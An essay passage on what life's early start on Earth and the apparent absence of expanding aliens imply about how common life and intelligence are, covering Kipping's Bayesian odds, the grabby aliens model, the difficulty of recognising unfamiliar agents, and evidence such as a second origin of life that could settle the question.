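Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated both the rate at which life arises and the time intelligence needs to evolve, which earlier work had fixed in advance. He found that undisputed fossils favour a fast origin of life by at least 2.8 to one, and that the odds are three to two that intelligence is rare.

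The evidence has since become stronger. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new estimate that the common ancestor of all known life lived 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. For dates this early, his formula for the minimum odds is

T / (2t),

where T is the length of the habitable window and t is how long life took to appear. With T = 5.304 and t = 0.204, this gives 13 to one. The 2 is there because the minimum assumes that intelligence is a hard step. If life is hard as well, it is the earlier of two hard steps, which makes an early date about twice as likely as it would be for a single one.

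Kipping warns that the new date may not survive further study, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare. Odds of thirteen to one are also modest compared with the disagreement about the chemistry. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) uses information theory to argue that there are formidable obstacles to assembling a working cell in the time available. Someone convinced by that argument could accept Kipping's calculation and still think life is very rare.

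### Which civilisations we would see

Civilisations that expand are easier to notice than those that don't. If one civilisation in 1,000 spread to a million planetary systems and the others never left their own, the expanding civilisations would hold 99.9% of the inhabited systems.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and his co-authors use the same idea to explain why humanity appeared so early. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so if intelligence usually takes a very long time to evolve, most of it should appear far in the future. In their "grabby aliens" model, some civilisations spread quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. Civilisations like ours must therefore appear before the space fills up, which would make our early date unsurprising.

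The model also gives a reason why we might see none of these aliens. If a civilisation 100 million light years away spreads at half the speed of light, its light reaches us 100 million years before it does. At 90% of the speed of light, the warning lasts only 11 million years. The faster civilisations expand, the fewer observers will see them coming. (Astronomers have also searched only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible signals, so our failure to find anyone is weak evidence about civilisations that don't expand.)

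One speculative argument is that the founders of spacefaring civilisations would have similar values. Before a civilisation can spread through space, one kind of chemistry has to produce life faster than others, one species has to dominate its planet, and a few groups within that species have to gain control of the most powerful technology. The survivors of these contests would probably need to co-operate in large groups, and civilisations that were reckless with dangerous weapons would tend to destroy themselves before they could spread.

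This makes some abilities likely, but it narrows values much less. A species might co-operate well to build temples or to wipe out its neighbours. The proposed list of winning traits also relies heavily on one example, human history, and includes traits such as free markets and highly paid engineers. If a few civilisations end up with most of the universe, we should give their traits more weight when predicting who lives there, but we have never observed any such civilisation.

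### Agents that people fail to recognise

We can also overlook an agent that is right in front of us. We take what Dennett called the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The stance works well for a chess program, which we can expect to save its queen even if we know nothing about its code. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really is a believer. But we can only discover that by trying the strategy, and we try it much more readily on some things than on others.

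People readily see agency in things that move at a speed they can follow. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one of them described it purely as shapes in motion, and most of the others described characters who chased, fought or hid. A climbing bean moves too slowly to give this impression. It circles in the air until it touches something it can climb, which looks like stillness to a person standing beside it, but in a speeded-up film it seems to be searching. Trading programs act too fast, and can respond to one another thousands of times before a person notices that anything has happened.

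Our ancestors may have had good reason to see agents that weren't there. If running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy and ignoring a lion does harm equivalent to losing 1,000, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1%. The habit can therefore be useful even if nearly all the alarms are false. But it makes us alert to things like lions and doesn't help us notice slow, scattered or unfamiliar agents.

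In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent without choosing a frame of reference. They consider four properties that people often require of an agent: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having goals, and adapting. Whether a system has each property depends on choices such as where we draw the boundary and which goals we count. For example, someone who draws the boundary around each ant will describe thousands of simple agents, while someone who draws it around the colony will describe one agent that moves to a new nest when the old one floods. Two people could therefore count the agents in a forest and get different totals without either making a mistake.

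A computer could search for agents without relying on human intuitions. One experimental program searches unlabelled measurements for groups of variables that are nearly independent of everything else once their inputs and outputs are known. Those inputs and outputs correspond to the Markov blanket in Friston's theory. But the program has its own biases. It merged simulated agents that shared resources, and counted several machines as one if they always did the same thing. It also tended to misclassify parts that rarely changed, so it would probably misclassify a hibernating animal.

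### What would correct the sample

Finding an independent origin of life would help most. Suppose again that life arises on either 1 planet in 10 or 1 in a billion. If astronomers found that it had arisen independently on the first other planet they examined, that would favour the 1-in-10 rate by 100 million to one. People who disagree about what our own existence shows could agree on this, because we would be here whether or not that planet had life.

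The second origin would have to be independent of ours, though. Rocks travel between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes might be our relatives. Proteins built from the mirror images of our amino acids would be good evidence that they weren't, but finding the same forms as ours would tell us little, since two separate origins could easily end up with the same forms. Life from another star is less likely to be related to us. Kipping calculates that an object from outside the solar system hits Earth only about once in 200 million years, so for life to have arrived that way as early as it appeared here, nearly all such objects would have to carry it.

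Telescopes may provide a larger sample. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets. If the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find many planets with simpler life and very few with much oxygen. Neither result would directly measure how often simple life leads to intelligence.

*Origins of life* discusses whether synthetic biology and artificial life could reveal the mechanisms that produce living things. Synthetic organisms can already show that some features shared by known life are unnecessary. In 2014 Floyd Romesberg and his colleagues reported *E. coli* that could copy DNA containing an extra pair of artificial letters, which showed that a cell can work with more than the usual four. But the researchers had to supply the new letters, and every other part of the cell came from the same ancestor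 as ours, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such a design would arise on its own.

Simulated evolution can provide a complete list of failures, which the fossil record lacks. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues studied programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computing time. The ability to do the most complex logical task evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler tasks also earned a reward, and in none of 50 when only the most complex task did. These are real frequencies because they count every unsuccessful population, but they apply only to the world the researchers built, and the researchers knew in advance which ability to look for.
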